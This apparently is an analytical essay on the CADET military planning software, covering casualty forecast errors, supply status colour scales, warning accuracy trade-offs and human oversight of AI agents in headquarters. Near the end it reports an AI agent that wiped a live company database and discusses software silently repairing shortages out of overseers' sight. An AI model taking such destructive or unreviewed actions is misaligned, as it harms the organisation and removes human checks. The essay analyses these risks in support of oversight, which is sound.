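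Professional casualty forecasts can be far off, as they were for the 1991 Gulf War. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, compared the forecasts of Third Army, the headquarters that planned the Army's part in the war, with those of Dupuy's group. Third Army forecast as many as 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days of fighting. Dupuy's group forecast 3,337 for a war of 42 days. The actual total was 519 (102 killed and 417 wounded), and the ground fighting ended after 100 hours. Dupuy's forecast was more than six times the actual total, and Third Army's upper figure was nearly 40 times the total.

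The Army manual of the time gave planners a table of daily loss rates, which Anderson reproduces. A division attacking a position would lose 3.8 per cent of its strength in battle on the first day and 1.9 per cent on each later day. Against a fortified zone, it would lose 6.3 per cent on the first day. For a division of 12,000, a planner who changed "position" to "fortified zone" would raise the first day's losses from 456 to 756. The calculation did not include the enemy's strength. The rates came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War.

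Planners also had uncertain information about enemy strength. The operations order for VII Corps, one of Third Army's main formations, put most Iraqi units at 75 per cent capability without explanation. Under CADET's formula, halving that number would lower forecast American losses by only a quarter, so an error in enemy strength alone could not account for a forecast 40 times too high.

Anderson argues that overestimating losses was harmful because the military gave medical support priority over combat power when it allocated logistics. A reviewer should therefore question a high casualty figure as closely as a low one. The Gulf War was a single, very one-sided campaign, so it cannot establish that Dupuy's method is generally better than officers' judgement. It does show why agreement among officers is a poor substitute for comparing estimates with actual losses.

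### Tests against past battles

Analysts have tested Dupuy's methods on many other battles. According to The Dupuy Institute's *TDI and the TNDM*, his later model, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM), starts from a loss rate of 4 per cent for attackers and 6 per cent for defenders. It then multiplies these rates by factors for posture, terrain, weather, surprise, the balance of forces and other conditions.

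The model's original validation covered 149 engagements and mainly supports its use for battles of one to three days. For shorter battles, the model scaled a day's losses in proportion to the battle's length, so it predicted one-eighth as many losses for a three-hour fight as for a 24-hour one. Lawrence (1996), in *Time and the TNDM*, expected this to underestimate casualties, because a long battle has quiet periods and a short one usually does not. This matters for software like CADET, whose tasks may last only an hour or two.

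Lawrence then tested the model on 76 battalion-level engagements, from the First World War to the decades after 1945. It projected average losses of 5.75 per cent for attackers and 17.93 per cent for defenders, but the real averages were 9.50 and 26.59 per cent. Projections for individual engagements were worse than these averages suggest, with a typical error of 10.73 percentage points for attackers, which is more than their average loss, and 27.49 points for defenders.

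The model's projections were especially inaccurate when one side fought on regardless of casualties. At Tu-Vu, in Indochina, the Viet Minh attackers lost 1,200 of their 7,000 men and the Moroccan defenders lost 250 of 420. The model projected losses of 208 for the attackers and 140 for the defenders.

Lawrence responded with two corrections. The first raised losses in any battle shorter than four hours to the four-hour level, on the reasoning that people define a battle as a fight to a result, however short. The second multiplied both sides' losses by 2.5 if either army put its mission far ahead of limiting casualties. *Validating A Combat Model (Part XIII)* (Lawrence, 2019), a reprint of a 1997 article, gives the share of projections that came close after these changes.

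| Period | Attacker's loss within 5 points | Defender's loss within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 70% | 70% |
| Second World War | Almost 75% | Almost 75% |
| After 1945 | 60% | About 55% |

Lawrence expected critics to call the corrections "fudges" and defended the reasoning behind them. The multiplier of 2.5 has some independent support, because Lawrence derived it from seven battles involving Japanese forces and found that it also fit the later wars, despite expecting it to be too high for other armies. But the scores in the table come from the same engagements that Lawrence used to develop the corrections. The First World War results also depend on a fourfold multiplier that a colleague had added based on experience. Lawrence therefore planned a further test on new battles.

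A later study, *Forecasting Wounded-In-Action Casualty Rates for Ground Combat Operations*, did keep some of its data back for testing. D'Souza, Zouris and colleagues built a new statistical model on 70 per cent of 291 operations from the Second World War to Afghanistan. They used the remaining 87 to compare it with two older methods, the one from Dupuy's 1990 book, which CADET's developers had adapted, and the tool that US military medical planners were using at the time.

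The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted to factors, Dupuy's forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of about 3.3, the official tool's by 3.0 and the new model's by 2.3. If the new model forecasts 100 wounded, a typical error would put the real number at about 44 or 227. CADET's developers had reason to be wary of Dupuy's original figures, but these results do not show that the officers' version was better.

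D'Souza and colleagues' model covers the wounded but not the dead, and its evidence on fighting a comparably equipped enemy comes from the Second World War and Korea. The researchers also relied on expert judgement where they had too little data. A planner using the model can choose whether the United States or the enemy has the advantage. Against a comparably equipped enemy, that choice changes the forecast by a factor of 2.3, as much as the model's typical error, so a reviewer should ask who made the choice and why.

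Other researchers fit their formulas to simulated battles. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) uses 500 runs of a simulated meeting engagement to estimate loss rates for Lanchester equations, in which each side's losses depend on the other side's strength. Simulations provide plentiful and consistent data, but a formula that fits the data closely will also reproduce any mistakes in the simulation, much as CADET's formula would reproduce mistakes in the officers' estimates.

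### How errors spread through a plan

CADET reads each unit's strength at the start of a task, so the losses from one fight affect the next. Suppose a battalion makes three attacks, each against a fresh enemy equal to the battalion's original strength, and the formula gives a 10 per cent loss when the sides are even. The first attack leaves the battalion at 90 per cent. Because it is now weaker than its enemy, it loses 10.4 per cent of its original strength in the second attack and 11.0 per cent in the third, which leaves it at about 69 per cent.

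If each enemy force is twice as strong as expected, the battalion loses 13.3, 14.1 and 15.1 points in the three attacks and finishes at about 57 per cent. The difference after the first attack is only about three points, which a reviewer might reasonably ignore. It grows to about 11 points by the end of the third, and the plan may include a fourth task for the battalion.

Losses can also affect supplies. If the battery in the minefield example loses two of its six guns, its mission takes 30 minutes instead of 20 and uses more fuel. A battalion waiting for the minefield then runs its engines for ten more minutes, which burns half a point of fuel at 3 points an hour. A two-hour delay would burn 6 points, three times the margin in the earlier fuel example. A longer wait may also make the battalion miss its delivery, especially if the trucks have another unit to supply.

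In D’Souza and colleagues' model, an operation that lasts twice as long has a daily rate of wounded about 27 per cent lower, so the total number of wounded rises by about 45 per cent instead of doubling. In the supply balance, an operation that lasts twice as long uses twice the fuel if the daily rate stays the same. A planner who learns that an operation will take longer therefore can't scale every figure by the same factor.

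CADET is fast enough for a planner to test these effects together. The planner can run the plan with the expected enemy strength and again with double that figure, then do the same with a higher fuel rate or a later delivery. The exact estimates matter less if the battalion has enough strength and fuel for its last task in every run. If one change leaves it short, the staff knows which figure to confirm before the commander approves the plan.

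## How colours and flags direct a planner's attention

A CADET plan can contain 500 actions, but a planner has time to test only a few figures in this way. The display's colours and messages influence which figures the planner tests.

### CADET's warnings

CADET's table of supplies and losses has a column for each period, and its red and black cells show the reviewer which unit is running short, of what, and when. Kott and colleagues do not give the percentages at which the colours change, so a red cell could mean that the unit cannot complete its next task, or only that its stock has fallen below some fixed level.

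Coloured cells can also make one problem look like several. A unit that runs low stays low until a delivery arrives, so six red cells in a row may come from a single late truck. The reviewer should start with the earliest red cell, because help has to arrive before the time it marks.

When CADET over-commits a unit, it labels one activity "questionable", even if the conflict began with another. In the earlier example, it would probably label the minefield, because it had already scheduled the bridge. A reviewer who looks only at the labelled activity could miss the easiest remedy, which is to give the bridge to the other battery.

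CADET offers some help in tracing such conflicts. Users can click through from an activity in the synchronization matrix to the units that perform it and their locations. The program also tracks how fully the plan uses each unit, and Ground and colleagues point out that this lets users look for resources to apply elsewhere.

The cue to move the supply vehicles forward gives the planner the most to work with.

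| Warning | What it shows | What the planner still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Red or black cell | Which unit is short, of what, and when | Why the stock fell, which task will suffer, and where more could come from |
| "Questionable" activity | Which activity would over-commit a unit | Which other activity needs the same unit, whether the conflict matters, and which activity to change |
| Cue to move supply vehicles | The distance is too great for the planned operations, and a move forward would shorten it | Whether the new position is safe, and whether a slower advance would be better |

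A warning that includes a remedy saves time, but it can keep the planner from considering other remedies. For example, if a warning suggests moving supply vehicles closer to the enemy, the planner might not consider pausing the advance for two hours, which a commander might prefer to exposing the vehicles to attack.

### Reading a plan that someone else made

Reviewers have to interpret these warnings within a plan they did not write. In experiments with CADET, users had some difficulty understanding its synchronization matrix, even though it had the conventional layout. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but much less well for presenting someone else's.

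The invented matrix from earlier contains the entry "Battery fires 250 rounds at the counter-attack". Planners who worked through the battle by hand would remember why they chose 250 rounds and when they expected the trucks, so if the battery's ammunition cell turned red, they would already know which assumption was doubtful. A reviewer who received the same table from a program would have the number without the discussion behind it, and would have to look for the doubtful assumption.

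The size of CADET's matrices may also have caused difficulty, since they were unusually detailed and users found them hard to navigate. Kott and colleagues mention both size and missing reasoning but do not separate their effects, and they do not report how many users struggled or what those users misread. Hiding minor activities would help if size was the main problem, but if the problem was missing reasoning, a shorter matrix would be just as hard to interpret unless the program showed why it made each choice. Giving officers a CADET matrix cut to the size of a handmade one would help settle the question.

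CADET's developers built only a minimal interface because they expected the program to run inside a larger system with its own displays. They concluded that computer-generated plans need a different kind of presentation, but they did not test one.

### The Army's status colours

US Army units report their supplies in green, amber, red and black, from well stocked to nearly empty. Army manuals leave the format of these reports to the unit. Barron (2025), in *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, an article by a logistics trainer at Fort Irwin, writes that each brigade must decide what percentage each colour stands for and what action it triggers. (A LOGSTAT is a logistics status report.)

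One Army regulation does set percentages, according to Jackson in *Black on Ammunition, Green on Forecasting*. Jackson was the supply officer of the 2nd Infantry Division's artillery headquarters, which used its own scale during a large command exercise. That scale counted stock as full at the level where logisticians report black. The table converts the scale to shares of the actual full stock, assuming that logisticians report black at 50 per cent.

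| Scale | Green | Amber | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Regulation 700-138 (2018), as Jackson reports it | 90% or more | 70–89% | 60–69% | Under 50% |
| Past practice in units, according to Barron | 90% or more | Below 90% | From 70% down | Not given |
| 2nd Infantry Division's artillery | About 50% | About 37.5% | Under 25% | None left |

The regulation's scale, as Jackson gives it, has no colour for a stock between 50 and 59 per cent. Other units use different thresholds. In Belzer's *Assessment-based sustainment reporting* (2018), a unit with 10,003 gallons of fuel, just over half its capacity, is amber, and one with 9,904 gallons is red. On the regulation's scale, the second unit would be black. Belzer notes that a soldier may be measuring this fuel by dipping a wooden rod into the tank, which is not precise enough to detect a 99-gallon difference.

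The same stock can therefore have very different colours. Suppose that a full load for the battery in the invented matrix is 400 rounds. After the attack on the hill it has 150 left, or 37.5 per cent, which is black under the regulation and amber on the artillery's scale. A reviewer who sees a colour in a plan should first find out which scale produced it, particularly if the software and the staff use different ones.

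None of these scales compares the stock with what the unit needs. At 0600 the battery has all of its 400 rounds and is green on every scale, but the plan requires 500 rounds before the next delivery. Another battery with 180 rounds would be black on the regulation's scale, even if its only task needed 50.

Barron quotes a warning in the 2019 Army doctrine manual on sustainment that giving a commander "a bunch of numbers with percentages and colors is useless" without analysis and a recommendation.

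### What a green report can hide

A colour shows how much of a supply a unit has left, but not how fast the unit is using it. Suppose two batteries each become critically short of ammunition at 40 per cent. The first has 88 per cent left and uses 1 percentage point an hour, so it will be critically short in 48 hours. The second has 95 per cent left but uses 11 points an hour, so it will be critically short in 5 hours.

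| | Stock now | Colour under the regulation | Time until critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First battery | 88% | Amber | 48 hours |
| Second battery | 95% | Green | 5 hours |

A planner who follows the colours will look at the first battery and may not look at the second until it is too late to send a truck. CADET can also graph a unit's supplies over the whole plan, so the planner can easily see a steep fall without having to subtract one table cell from the next.

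Forecasts can also hide a sudden fall in stocks, because logisticians often assume that a force will use ammunition at a steady rate throughout an operation. Jackson's headquarters instead forecast ammunition use separately for each phase, because it expected to fire most of its long-range rockets early. It found that it would need a resupply in the second phase instead of the third, two days sooner than the steady rate implied.

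Averages hide differences between units. If nine platoons have all their ammunition and the tenth has none, the average is 90 per cent, and the regulation's scale shows the whole group as green. Jackson's headquarters received ammunition reports that combined all units into one total, so it had to ask for daily figures by unit and rocket type to see what was left to fire. Rocket type matters because a launcher may have plenty of short-range rockets but none that can reach a distant target.

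The opposite rule gives the group the colour of its weakest member. The U.S. Army's *TM 5-6100-224-ESC*, a manual for rating the condition of equipment, uses this rule, giving a system the lowest rating of any of its components. The rule would expose the empty platoon among the ten, but it would also produce many warnings. If each platoon is red a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the ten is red about 65 per cent of the time. The group's colour would also be the same whether one platoon was empty or all ten were. A display could avoid both faults by showing the count, such as "nine green, one black".

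A green cell may also be out of date. Barron describes platoons that ran out of time to count their supplies and reported "No change". Barron advises supply officers to compare each report with the forecast and call the unit if the two disagree, for example when its fuel drops from 100 to 15 per cent even though it has not moved.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A flag on a real shortage is a hit, a flag on a sound activity is a false alarm, and a real shortage without a flag is a miss. Suppose a plan contains 500 activities, 10 of which have a real shortage, and the software flags 90 per cent of the shortages and 5 per cent of the sound activities.

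| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shortage | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound activity | 24.5 | 465.5 | 490 |
| Total | 33.5 | 466.5 | 500 |

About 34 flags appear, and only about 27 per cent of them mark real shortages. The software correctly leaves 95 per cent of the sound activities unflagged, but there are 49 sound activities for every shortage, so the 5 per cent it wrongly flags outnumber the shortages it catches.

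If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an activity, checking all the flagged ones takes about 17 minutes and finds nine shortages, while finding the tenth means checking all the others, which takes nearly four hours. Kott and colleagues expected users to arrive at a satisfactory plan within 5 to 30 minutes, which leaves no time to check the unflagged activities. It is therefore sensible for a reviewer to check only the flagged ones, even though this misses a tenth of the shortages.

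Software can produce fewer false alarms by raising the risk threshold for flagging an activity, but it will then miss more faulty activities. Suppose the program gives every activity a risk score, and the scores of sound and faulty activities form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With the rates in the example, the centres of the curves are 2.93 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold then has the following effect.

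| Threshold | Sound activities flagged | Shortages flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Shortages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 20% | 98% | 108 | 9% | 0.2 |
| Low | 10% | 95% | 59 | 16% | 0.5 |
| As in the example | 5% | 90% | 34 | 27% | 1.0 |
| High | 1% | 73% | 12 | 60% | 2.7 |
| Very high | 0.2% | 52% | 6 | 84% | 4.8 |

Raising the threshold from the example's level to the high one removes about 20 false alarms and adds 1.7 missed shortages. At 30 seconds a check, this saves the reviewer about ten minutes. The change is a poor choice if one of the missed shortages leaves a battery without shells during a counter-attack, but it could be worthwhile if the extra flags would otherwise lead the reviewer to stop checking flags altogether.

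The share of flags that are real also depends on the plan. If the same software checks a better plan with only two shortages, it produces about 27 flags, of which fewer than two are real. The flags are much less reliable for this plan, so a reviewer cannot assume that their accuracy will stay the same from one plan to the next.

Barron recommends a higher threshold for supply warnings, which means raising the flag at a lower stock level. Units that turn red at 70 per cent may call for an emergency delivery when they need less than one truckload of fuel. Barron wants them to use more of their stock and wait for the planned delivery.

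Unnecessary deliveries tie up trucks and soldiers. In Barron's example, several battalions each ask for 5,000 gallons of fuel they have no room to store. The brigade passes on a request for more than 15,000 gallons, and the division sends four fuel trucks and eight soldiers on a delivery that isn't needed. But a later warning leaves less time to act. If a unit uses 3 percentage points of its supply an hour, a warning at 40 per cent comes ten hours later than one at 70 per cent. Barron writes that staffs can usually borrow supplies or request more if they identify a shortfall 24 to 48 hours ahead, whereas a unit that reports black without warning may have to stop.

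Better information helps the program flag more of the shortages and fewer of the sound activities. If more accurate stock reports and use rates separated the two bell curves by four standard deviations, the program could flag 95 per cent of the shortages and only 1 per cent of the sound activities. The reviewer would see about 14 flags, and two-thirds of them would mark real shortages.

### Experiments on cueing

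In the arithmetic, the reviewer checks every flag and spends whatever time remains on the other activities. Experiments suggest that a marker can also draw attention away from things the viewer would otherwise notice.

Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, studied displays that overlay symbols on the user's view of the world. Cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected targets in the same scene, an effect called attentional tunnelling. The size of this effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

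Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) later examined what happens when a cue is wrong. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, they compared several kinds of cue in an augmented-reality headset. In each trial, the 56 participants saw an object and then looked for it in a room containing 48 objects. A wrong cue led them to a different object, which may have looked plausible. As the title indicates, the cues made searches fast and accurate, but people sometimes followed them too readily.

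These two studies concern different errors. The unexpected targets in Yeh's study resemble a shortage that the software fails to flag, or a kind of fault it has no flag for. A wrong cue in the headset resembles a false alarm. A false alarm may waste a planner's time, and if the planner responds to a false fuel warning by sending a truck, another unit may lose the delivery it needed.

The results may not transfer fully to staff work. A person searching a scene has to find an object among others, whereas a planner can return to a table, recalculate a figure or ask a colleague, which should make it easier to recover from a misleading flag. But a planner cannot see 100 missing rounds the way a searcher can see an object. The planner has to compare the fires row with the logistics row to discover the shortfall, and has little reason to do so if the flags are elsewhere.

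Belzer writes that officers of every branch have seen someone tell a commander that a unit is nearly out of a supply, and later learn that the report was wrong or that the supply did not affect any coming mission. Software that colours cells by percentage alone would produce both kinds of false alarm, because it would repeat an incorrect stock report and would colour a unit black even if that unit had nothing left to do.

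### Displays tried in exercises

Two Army headquarters have replaced the usual colour scheme in large exercises. The 593rd Expeditionary Sustainment Command, a logistics headquarters, did so in Warfighter Exercise 17-04, for which Belzer was its lead support planner. Its commanders rated a supply red or black if the current flow would force the fighting units to pause or halt. Otherwise, they rated it green if the unit was receiving enough to build up its stock, and amber if deliveries only kept pace with use.

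The headquarters also drew each supply as a wave that fell as units used it and rose with each delivery. A horizontal line marked the amount a unit had to receive in each delivery cycle to keep its stock steady. The height of the waves showed staff how much the trucks delivered, and the distance between them showed how often they came. A fast decline that a green cell would hide appears in such a chart as a series of waves that don't reach the line.

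A planner can learn more about consequences from these colours than from a percentage, but the colours depend on the commander's judgement. An optimistic commander could report amber for a unit that is about to stop. Planning software could do part of this assessment by comparing each unit's stock with what its tasks require before the next delivery. For the battery in the invented matrix, it would show a shortage of 100 rounds from the start, while the battery still has a full stock. The commander would then have to explain any decision to report amber despite that figure.

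The 2nd Infantry Division's artillery combined its own colour scale with daily counts of each rocket type and forecasts up to 96 hours ahead. Its supply section attended targeting meetings, so the forecasts reflected what the guns and launchers were about to do. Belzer and Jackson both judged their new methods a success, but each had helped run the method, and neither compared its results with those of a second staff using the ordinary colours. The exercises therefore do not show how many shortages the new displays helped people find.

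Jackson's account shows how a warning can lead to a decision. Logisticians had limited the supply of the most important rockets, and the headquarters forecast that it would be red or black on two types, the M30 and the M26A2, around the start of the fourth phase. It decided against saving ammunition and planned to fire the accurate, long-range M30 first, then move its launchers closer to the front and use the shorter-range M26A2. If both ran out, it would switch to the M31, which needed a more exact location for each target. By the time the cells turned black, the staff would know where the launchers had to be and what the division's scouts and sensors had to provide.

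## What happens when nobody acts on the warning

The artillery headquarters in that exercise foresaw its rocket shortage and planned around it. CADET's published table of supplies and losses shows an earlier stage, when the program has projected a shortage but no one has responded yet.

### The figures for battalion 1-43

Kott and colleagues' table tracks several units across eight columns. These are its percentages for two battalions, 1-42 and 1-43, and for the reserve, the force a commander holds back for emergencies and opportunities.

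| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-43 tank ammunition | 59 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 31 |
| 1-43 fuel | 64 | 61 | 58 | 55 | 52 | 49 | 46 | 42 |
| 1-43 personnel | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| 1-43 weapons | 87 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 81 | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| 1-42 tank ammunition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 87 |
| 1-42 fuel | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
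| 1-42 personnel | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| 1-42 weapons | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 83 | 78 |
| Reserve fuel | 80 | 78 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| Reserve personnel and weapons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Battalion 1-43 uses 4 percentage points of its tank ammunition per column. At that rate, the 31 per cent it has at the end would last almost eight more columns. Its fuel would last about 13, so the ammunition would run out first. If losses continued at the same pace, the battalion would still have about three-quarters of its soldiers and two-thirds of its weapons when its tank ammunition ran out. Its mortar ammunition falls by the same percentages, so the mortars could not take over. None of the stocks in the table rises, which suggests that the plan sends these units no deliveries during this period.

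On the Army regulation's colour scale, 1-43 would turn black in the fourth column. The first three figures for 1-43 fall between red and black, where the scale assigns no colour.

Kott and colleagues do not state how much time a column covers. A planner would need to know this to judge whether there is still time to borrow or request supplies.

### How one battalion's shortage reaches the reserve

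Kott and colleagues do not simulate the effects of the shortage, so this continuation is invented. Suppose 1-43 goes on using 4 points of ammunition per column. In column 12 it has to attack a ridge, which takes 25 points, but it has only 15 left. Battalion 1-42 is due to advance through the valley below the ridge in column 14. The commander is saving the reserve for an enemy counter-attack expected in column 16.

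| Column | In the plan | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1-43 takes the ridge | 1-43 runs out of tank ammunition three-fifths of the way through the attack |
| 13 | The reserve waits | The commander sends the reserve to finish the attack |
| 14 | 1-42 advances through the valley | 1-42 waits, because the enemy still holds part of the ridge |
| 16 | The reserve meets the counter-attack | The reserve is still on the ridge, and 1-42 meets the counter-attack alone |

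The display would flag 1-43's ammunition but not the reserve. CADET's printed routines plan later tasks as if the attack had all its ammunition, so the reserve would still appear at full strength and free to fight in column 16. A planner who checked the reserve's rows to see whether the force could cope with a setback would be reassured.

The program stores some of the links between these tasks as time limits in the commander's outline. A planner could follow these limits forward from the attack on the ridge to the advance through the valley. But they record only when the tasks should happen, not that 1-42 needs friendly forces to hold the ridge or that the reserve would have to step in if 1-43 failed.

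The shortage might also turn out to be harmless, for example if the enemy abandons the ridge after the first shots. A planner reporting the problem should therefore describe it as a risk to the later tasks, not as a forecast of defeat.

### Remedies and who can choose them

If somebody notices the shortage early enough, there are several ways to deal with it.

| Remedy | In the example | Who could choose it |
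|---|---|---|
| Deliver ammunition earlier | 10 points must reach 1-43 before column 12 | The program, if trucks are free |
| Give the attack to 1-42 | 1-42 has enough ammunition | The program, if the outline allows 1-42 to do the task |
| Shorten the attack | 1-43 has enough ammunition for three-fifths of it | The program, within the outline's limits; the commander, if the objective changes |
| Change the outline | The force attacks later or goes around the ridge | The commander |
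| Accept the risk | 1-43 attacks with 15 points | The commander, or the higher commander if the wider mission is at stake |

CADET already makes some of these choices. It can add deliveries and pick a unit for a task from the outline's list of permitted units. If 1-42 is on the list for the ridge, CADET can assign it the attack without departing from the commander's instructions. Otherwise, the change needs the commander's agreement.

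Giving the attack to 1-42 would use a battalion that still has 87 per cent of its tank ammunition but is quickly losing personnel and weapons. Over the last three columns it loses 11 points of personnel and 14 points of weapons, while 1-43 loses 3 and 4. If these trends continued to column 12, 1-42 would have about 70 per cent of its ammunition but only 59 per cent of its weapons, while 1-43 would have 15 per cent of its ammunition and about 71 per cent of its weapons. A program that chose by ammunition alone would therefore pick the battalion with the smaller share of its weapons left.

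Moving shells from 1-42 to 1-43 might be better. If both battalions have the same full load, transferring 10 percentage points of it would give 1-43 enough for the attack and leave 1-42 with about 60 per cent. The staff would still have to find trucks and a safe place for two units in combat to meet.

These options disappear as the attack approaches. If a delivery takes three columns to arrange, somebody must order it by column 9. Once 1-43 is fighting on the ridge, the remaining choices are to press on, break off the attack or send the reserve. A logistics officer might have arranged the delivery as a routine matter, but these are decisions for the commander.

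### Why a warning goes unanswered

A shortage can stay in the plan because no one looks at the warning, because someone looks but has no time to deal with it, or because someone understands the problem but cannot change the plan. Each failure needs a different solution.

The risk that no one looks at a warning grows as headquarters use more software. Several US defence offices are deploying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and some staff can build their own. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports a defence intelligence security official as saying that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs, warned of confident agents working without "a human who owns the call". A headquarters could address this by making a named officer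 responsible for every red cell. Requiring that officer to click "acknowledge" would not be enough, because a person can click without working out what the shortage means.

An officer who is already looking at the warning may need more time. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how people can keep the authority to decide but have little time to think because of the pace of operations. Their choices then depend partly on how an AI system ranks and frames information. If the warning about 1-43's ammunition appears below 30 less important ones, the officer may approve the plan before reaching it. Better ranking or an earlier warning would help more than another instruction to check carefully.

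In other cases the officer understands the shortage but does not control the trucks, or the battalions have already received their orders and started moving. The software may also let the officer view the plan but not edit it. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force will need new permissions, doctrine and training before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents. *Losing the Loop* adds that as systems become more autonomous, people's influence shifts towards design, programming and authorisation. If a wrong consumption rate is built into the software, an officer may need a contractor to correct it. The officer needs a quick way to reach someone who can make the change, since a clearer warning would only repeat what the officer already knows.

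Current tests of AI models would not show which of these failures is most common. They provide little evidence about time pressure, stress or military hierarchies, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on AI targeting and the law of war.

The published work on CADET also does not show what happens when nobody acts on a warning. Kott and colleagues describe experiments, not a military operation in which a force went into battle with a shortage from one of the program's plans. The accounts of supply problems in Iraq in 2003 concern planning figures and deliveries, and do not identify planning software as a cause.

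A US Senate committee has approved a proposal for a repository of AI system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such a repository could help investigators if it recorded who saw a warning, when they saw it and what they had permission to change. Without those details, investigators might be unable to tell whether a warning was ignored or an officer reported it in vain.

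### The human step in current systems

On 25 June 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network, a set of AI tools. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

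Like Admiral Correll's promise to keep a human in the loop, this assurance covers who decides, not who checks the options. The department's release is mainly about targeting and does not mention fuel or ammunition, although MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support operational planning. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight but does not explain how a person would check an option that arrives within seconds.

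Members of Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other research organisations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. They were concerned about software that identifies and recommends targets for people to approve, as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

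The witnesses were discussing targeting, but supply problems often leave more time to respond. A target may disappear within minutes, whereas the CADET table shows 1-43's ammunition falling steadily over eight columns. The extra time helps less if the software keeps producing new plans. A logistics officer who needs ten minutes to investigate a shortage cannot keep up with a plan that changes every five minutes, even if each version shows the shortage well in advance.

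The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover mission planning, and would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. President Trump separately ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House proposal explicitly covers operational planning, but it is less clear whether it would apply to a program that only reroutes ammunition trucks.

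### Should software repair routine shortages unasked?

CADET's resupply rules already fix some shortages without human approval, and newer software may do much more on its own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects militaries to adopt AI agents for logistics over the next few years.

The main argument for automatic repair is that it gives a better result when nobody responds. If the software only issues a warning, 1-43 runs out of ammunition. If it schedules a delivery, the battalion gets its shells unless a planner cancels the trucks. Automatic repair also leaves the staff with fewer warnings to check.

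Working out how many shells 1-43 needs takes only simple arithmetic, which an AI agent can pass to an ordinary calculation program. Critics' technical objection to such agents therefore has little force here. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that language models cannot reliably perform tasks that need more computation than their design allows.

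A more serious objection is that fixing one shortage can create another. Suppose the only available trucks are due to bring fuel to the reserve, whose fuel is at 71 per cent. The program could send them to 1-43 instead and remove the ammunition warning. If the reserve's fuel stayed above the warning level, the plan would show no problem, even though the reserve might not have enough fuel to reach the counter-attack.

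The program could also act on a false report and send ammunition to a unit that does not need it. Pashkov gives a more extreme example, in which a company's AI agent wiped a live database. A planner can cancel a mistaken delivery while it is still only in the plan, but cannot recover the lost time once the trucks have left.

Automatic repairs can also hide a problem with the commander's outline. If software keeps finding extra trucks for the 1-43 battalion, the commander may not realise that the unit has too many tasks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. Those people can't check a repair that the software makes without telling them.

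A simple calculation shows when automatic delivery is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of warnings that are real, *q* the share of real shortages that a person would fix in time, *c* the cost of a delivery and *L* the cost of leaving a real shortage unfixed. Assume that people never order unnecessary deliveries and that every delivery solves the problem. Leaving the decision to a person then costs *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*] per warning on average, while automatic delivery always costs *c*. Automatic delivery is cheaper when

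*L* ÷ *c* > (1 − *pq*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*)].

The next table uses the two levels of warning accuracy from the earlier examples. It shows how high the cost of an unfixed shortage must be, as a multiple of the cost of a delivery, before automatic delivery is the better choice.

| Share of warnings that are real | People fix 90% of real shortages | People fix 50% of real shortages |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 28 times | 6 times |
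| 67% | 6 times | 2 times |

Automatic delivery makes most sense when the warnings are accurate and the staff is too busy to respond to many of them. Even with poor warnings and an attentive staff, it could be worthwhile for a battalion about to attack, because running out of ammunition might be far worse than making 28 truck journeys. Automatic delivery would be wasteful for a unit with no fighting left to do.

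The calculation leaves out the harm to a unit that loses its trucks, so it applies only when there are spare trucks. Software could enforce that condition. The Institute for National Strategic Studies argues that limits on military AI work better when designers build them into the system and its rules for escalating decisions than when outsiders review the system occasionally. A program could, for example, send spare trucks to 1-43 and show the change to the logistics officer, but require approval before taking any from the reserve.

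## What trials with CADET found about quality, time and editing

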